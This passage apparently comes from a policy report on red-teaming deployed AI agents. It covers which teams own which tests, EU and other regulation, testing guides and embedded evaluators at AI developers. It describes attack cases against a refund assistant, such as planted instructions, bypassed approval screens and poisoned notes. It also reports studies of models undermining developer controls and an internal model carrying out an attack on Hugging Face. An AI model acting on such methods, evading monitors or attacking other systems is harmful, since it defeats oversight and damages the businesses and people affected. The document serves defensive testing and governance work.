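A deployer that agrees to test the whole system still has to decide which of its teams will do it. Microsoft's red team leaves repairs to the product teams, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one weakness may need several repairs. The red team also works with the company's Office of Responsible AI to define which kinds of content count as harmful.

Somebody also has to decide which flaws can remain. Majumdar and colleagues write that an organisation doesn't need to address every risk a red team identifies. A product team deciding alone may give more weight to a launch date than to a rare wrong payment. A security team deciding alone may never let the product launch, because its staff tend to be blamed for incidents but get little credit for a useful product. A risk team, or a senior manager who answers for both the savings and the losses, is in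 a better position to choose.

Goli, an engineer at the bank Capital One, divides responsibility by type of control. The team that manages accounts might own the agent's identity, and a risk owner its authorisation. The platform team would enforce limits while the agent runs, and security operations would keep the records. Each control needs a named owner with evidence that it worked, since a written policy of least privilege doesn't prove that, on the day of an incident, an agent had only the access it needed.

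This arrangement can leave the same gaps between a company's teams that exist between vendors. The accounts team can show that the assistant had the right identity, and the platform team can show that the approval screen appeared, while nobody checks whether the right customer got the money. One team therefore has to be responsible for testing the whole process, from the customer's email to the payment. The security team is the natural choice because it already has permission to attack the company's systems, but it may treat failures without an attacker as somebody else's job. The safety team, if there is one, should add cases in which nobody intends harm.

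People outside these teams also have useful knowledge. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) recommends involving legal, compliance and human resources staff, and Majumdar and colleagues want to include specialists in the field where the system will work. At the kettle company, that specialist is the clerk, who knows what a normal refund looks like. Even if the company has no security or safety team, it can ask an outside tester to look for problems, and someone other than the manager who bought the assistant can decide which ones to accept.

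### An owner for each test

The table assigns the kettle company's tests to whoever can both see the failure and fix it.

| Test | Owner | What the owner needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model tend to follow planted instructions? | Model developer | Examples of attacks that customers have seen |
| Can a refund request avoid the approval screen? | Maker of the assistant | Details of how the company connected its refund service |
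| Does a false note affect a later customer's request? | Maker of the assistant | Realistic examples of the company's notes |
| Does the parcel tool do only what its description says? | Delivery firm | A list of the ways customers' agents use the tool |
| Does the refund service reject approvals that belong to other refunds? | Kettle company's IT manager | Nothing |
| Does the supervisor notice a wrong refund? | Kettle company's head of customer service | A test version of the approval screen |
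| Can staff stop the assistant and cancel queued refunds? | Kettle company's operations manager | A way to revoke access to the hosted assistant |
| Can a customer's email cause a wrong payment through the assistant and the bookkeeping agent together, and does the answer change when either vendor updates its model? | Nobody | Test copies, logs and permission from both vendors, and notice of updates |

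Nobody owns the last test because nobody has everything it requires. Each vendor can examine its own agent but not the other's. The kettle company has both agents and would be responsible for both under the Cloud Security Alliance's model. But it can't see inside either one, and it needs permission to attack a vendor's servers. It could run harmless trial messages through its own accounts, but it wouldn't know when an update had made the results outdated.

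The company could ask both vendors for the missing items in its contracts. CoSAI recommends that contracts also state who pays and who makes repairs after a failure, because its framework leaves those matters to contracts, regulation and company policy. A large bank might get such terms, but the kettle company will probably have to accept the standard ones unless a law or an outside assessor gives it more to rely on. Meanwhile, it can remove the dangerous connection by letting the bookkeeping agent pay only credits the supervisor has approved, and the company can test that rule on its own.

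## What laws, standards and outside assessors provide

A law could require the kettle company's vendors to supply the test copies, logs and update notices that a small customer can't negotiate for itself. The obvious candidate is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act covers AI systems from outside the EU if people in the EU use their outputs. A British kettle company with customers in France may therefore have to comply.

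### Who must test what under the AI Act

The Act places most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, and fewer on deployers. The maker of the kettle company's assistant is the system's provider, and the developer of the model inside it is the model's provider.

Most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, but most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice but not retail refunds.

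The same software can be high-risk in one company and not in another, because the classification depends on how it is used. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Recruitment is one of the listed high-risk uses, so if the kettle company started using its assistant to rank job applicants, it would take on duties written for software makers.

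Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before sale against metrics chosen in advance. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Article 14 requires a design that lets people supervise and stop the system, and it mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months.

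These duties apply to the system as well as the model. But the provider tests its product before any customer has connected a database or a refund service, and Article 26 doesn't require the deployer to attack the finished installation. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that shows how little a test at one site can reveal about performance at another. After Anthropic improved an agent that ran a vending machine, the agent did much better in the company's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

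Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and fairly stable risks afterward. An agent that gains a new tool every few months fits neither assumption. They also doubt that the Act's rules on disclosure between providers and deployers solve the problem of responsibility being spread across many companies.

### The timetable now in force

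The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the technical standards before having to meet the requirements.

| Date | What applies from then |
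|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and the full enforcement role of the EU's AI Office |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) confirms the last two dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both the provider's and the deployer's duties. ComplexDiscovery notes that the start date for the AI Office's enforcement role has not changed. Because of the delay, a company that buys a high-risk agent in December 2026 can't yet rely on the Act to make the provider test it.

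### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only in Article 55, which covers models. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must test them adversarially and document the results. This duty is already binding. It applies to the company that trained the assistant's model if the model is capable enough, but not to the assistant's maker or the kettle company.

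In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how model providers can comply. Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out model evaluations (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The code allows exceptions, for example when a provider has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

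Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, while the Act contains little on malicious misuse. The code also covers systemic risks from agents built on these models. A wrong refund isn't a systemic risk, so a developer that follows the code closely may never test whether its agent issues wrong refunds.

### Older laws that reach the deployer

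Two EU laws that don't mention agents come closer to requiring a test of the whole deployment. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly, where appropriate to the risk. Britain kept this rule when it left the EU. The kettle company's assistant reads customer records, so the company has a legal reason to check whether one customer can use the assistant to obtain another's details. The article lets the company choose how to test.

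The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms that regulators select must commission a penetration test based on realistic threats at least every three years, and the testers work on live systems that support critical functions. If a bank uses an agent in one of those functions, the test could cover it, though three years is a long time between tests of an agent.

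### Binding law and advice elsewhere

In the United States, NIST and CAISI develop methods and give advice, but private companies don't have to follow it, and no NIST rule requires them to test the agents they deploy. NIST's 2026 request for information and CAISI's hijacking tests imposed no duties either. In February 2026, CAISI also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards and research on the security and identity of agents. This work covers tools and permissions as well as models.

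Some American states go further. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to have a third party audit their compliance with the law every year. These developers must also publish their approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. The audit doesn't extend to their customers' installations.

Singapore's advice is closer to system-level red teaming. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment and to decide which actions need human approval. It then recommends testing the whole workflow, including whether the agent calls its tools correctly and follows company policy. Where several agents work together, it recommends testing them separately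 and as a group. It also recommends releasing agents gradually and monitoring them afterwards, which may expose problems the tests missed.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also covers more than the model, and it too is only advice. A company can make such advice binding on a vendor by writing it into a contract.

### Lists and testing guides

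OWASP published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The risks it lists include hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and people's excessive trust in agents. Together they cover nearly the whole agent stack. Anyone can use the list, but a vendor's statement that it "tested against the OWASP list" doesn't show how many tests it ran for each risk.

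The Cloud Security Alliance's testing guide from 2025 is more practical. A summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists 12 categories of test, each with requirements and steps. Several go beyond the usual prompt injection tests:

- **Checker out of the loop:** testers breach a safety limit while the person or program meant to check the agent is unavailable, and measure how quickly the agent notices and reports this.
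- **Blast radius:** testers treat one agent as already compromised and see which connected systems its credentials can reach.
- **Untraceability:** testers check whether the records still show which agent or person was responsible for an action.

The guide recommends measuring the share of attacks that succeed and how long staff take to detect and contain an attack. At the kettle company, those times would show whether staff could stop a series of wrong refunds before the money was sent. The guide doesn't include threat modelling, which the alliance covers in a separate framework. A company that skips threat modelling could test all 12 categories and still spend most of its effort on unlikely attacks.

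### What a certificate attests

A certificate from an outside auditor is easier for a buyer to use than a test report, but buyers can misread it as proof that a particular agent resists attack. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. A company with this certificate has shown an auditor that its management system meets the standard. The auditor doesn't have to attack any of the company's agents.

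AIUC-1 is a standard written for agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. Certification requires outside testers to attack the agent and check its use of tools, and to repeat the tests at least every three months. The certificate attests that the vendor's product met the standard's requirements when the auditor and testers examined it. Such a certificate is much more relevant to the kettle company than one for a management system.

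Even so, the testers examine the vendor's product in a configuration they can access. If the kettle company later connects a refund service that accepts old approval numbers, the certificate does not cover that connection. Before relying on a certificate, the company needs to know which version, tools and settings it covers, and when the last tests took place.

Insurers have a financial reason to look for weaknesses in a company's agent, because they lose money if they underestimate the risk. An insurer that also writes the standard has a competing reason to keep the tests lenient, since stricter tests may mean fewer certified customers. Insurers also lack a long record of losses from agents, so premiums aren't yet a reliable guide to which precautions work. A policy could repay the kettle company for a wrong refund, depending on its terms, but it wouldn't undo the leak of a customer's address.

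### Evaluators inside the developers

Until 2026, outside assessors of the most advanced AI models mostly tested them before release, through the developer's standard API. They saw little of the monitoring, credentials and staff procedures around the models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development and depended on the controls around the models.

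In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues date the first one to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR also tested a live system for its October 2026 report on OpenAI's internal monitoring.

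On October 15, 2026, Anthropic made the arrangement more permanent. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and desks. The team's access roughly matches that of Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

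METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, under terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

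OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

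| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
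| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential information from their reports. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, rule out removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

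Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This matters a lot for public scrutiny because such a model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. It matters less to the kettle company, which can buy only released models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

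### How much independence these terms allow

The case for embedded assessors is strongest where a failure depends on things that the developer can't easily show an outsider by email. A tester working on site can ask why a monitor ignored an alert, look at the next log and follow up an unexpected result. Charnock and colleagues also argue that agreeing on access in advance would speed up investigations after an incident. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

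Readers outside the company get much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but it is also an early test of publication under such agreements. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but can't check the reasoning. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described in October.

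Anthropic has compared the arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that it has close social ties to people at AI companies. METR has disclosed that it has such ties and works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI developers. These objections predate the October terms, but the one about authority still holds, because METR can report a weak control but can't order Anthropic to fix it. The vulnerabilities METR found in March are some evidence that an assessor with close ties can still produce unwelcome results.

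A developer can also decline to take part. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic chose in September 2026 not to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and a named senior employee who must respond to the findings. They also want a way to escalate serious unresolved problems to the board and eventually to a government body. Those terms would make findings harder to ignore, but somebody with legal power would still have to enforce them.

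An assessor that depends on fees from the company it examines may hesitate to publish bad news. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. Assessors that don't charge fees need other funding. METR reported in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Few organisations could raise that much, and those that do depend on their donors.

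Money alone doesn't produce enough qualified testers. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers expertise and repeatable tests important, as well as access. Assessors also take up the time of the developer's engineers, who have to explain the systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

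All these arrangements concern the companies that build the models. The assessors at OpenAI are concentrating on training and internal use, and none of the published agreements provides for examining a customer's mailbox, refund service or approval screen. A public finding about a released model might lead the kettle company to restrict its assistant or choose another model, but the company would still have to find the old approval numbers itself or pay a tester to look for them.
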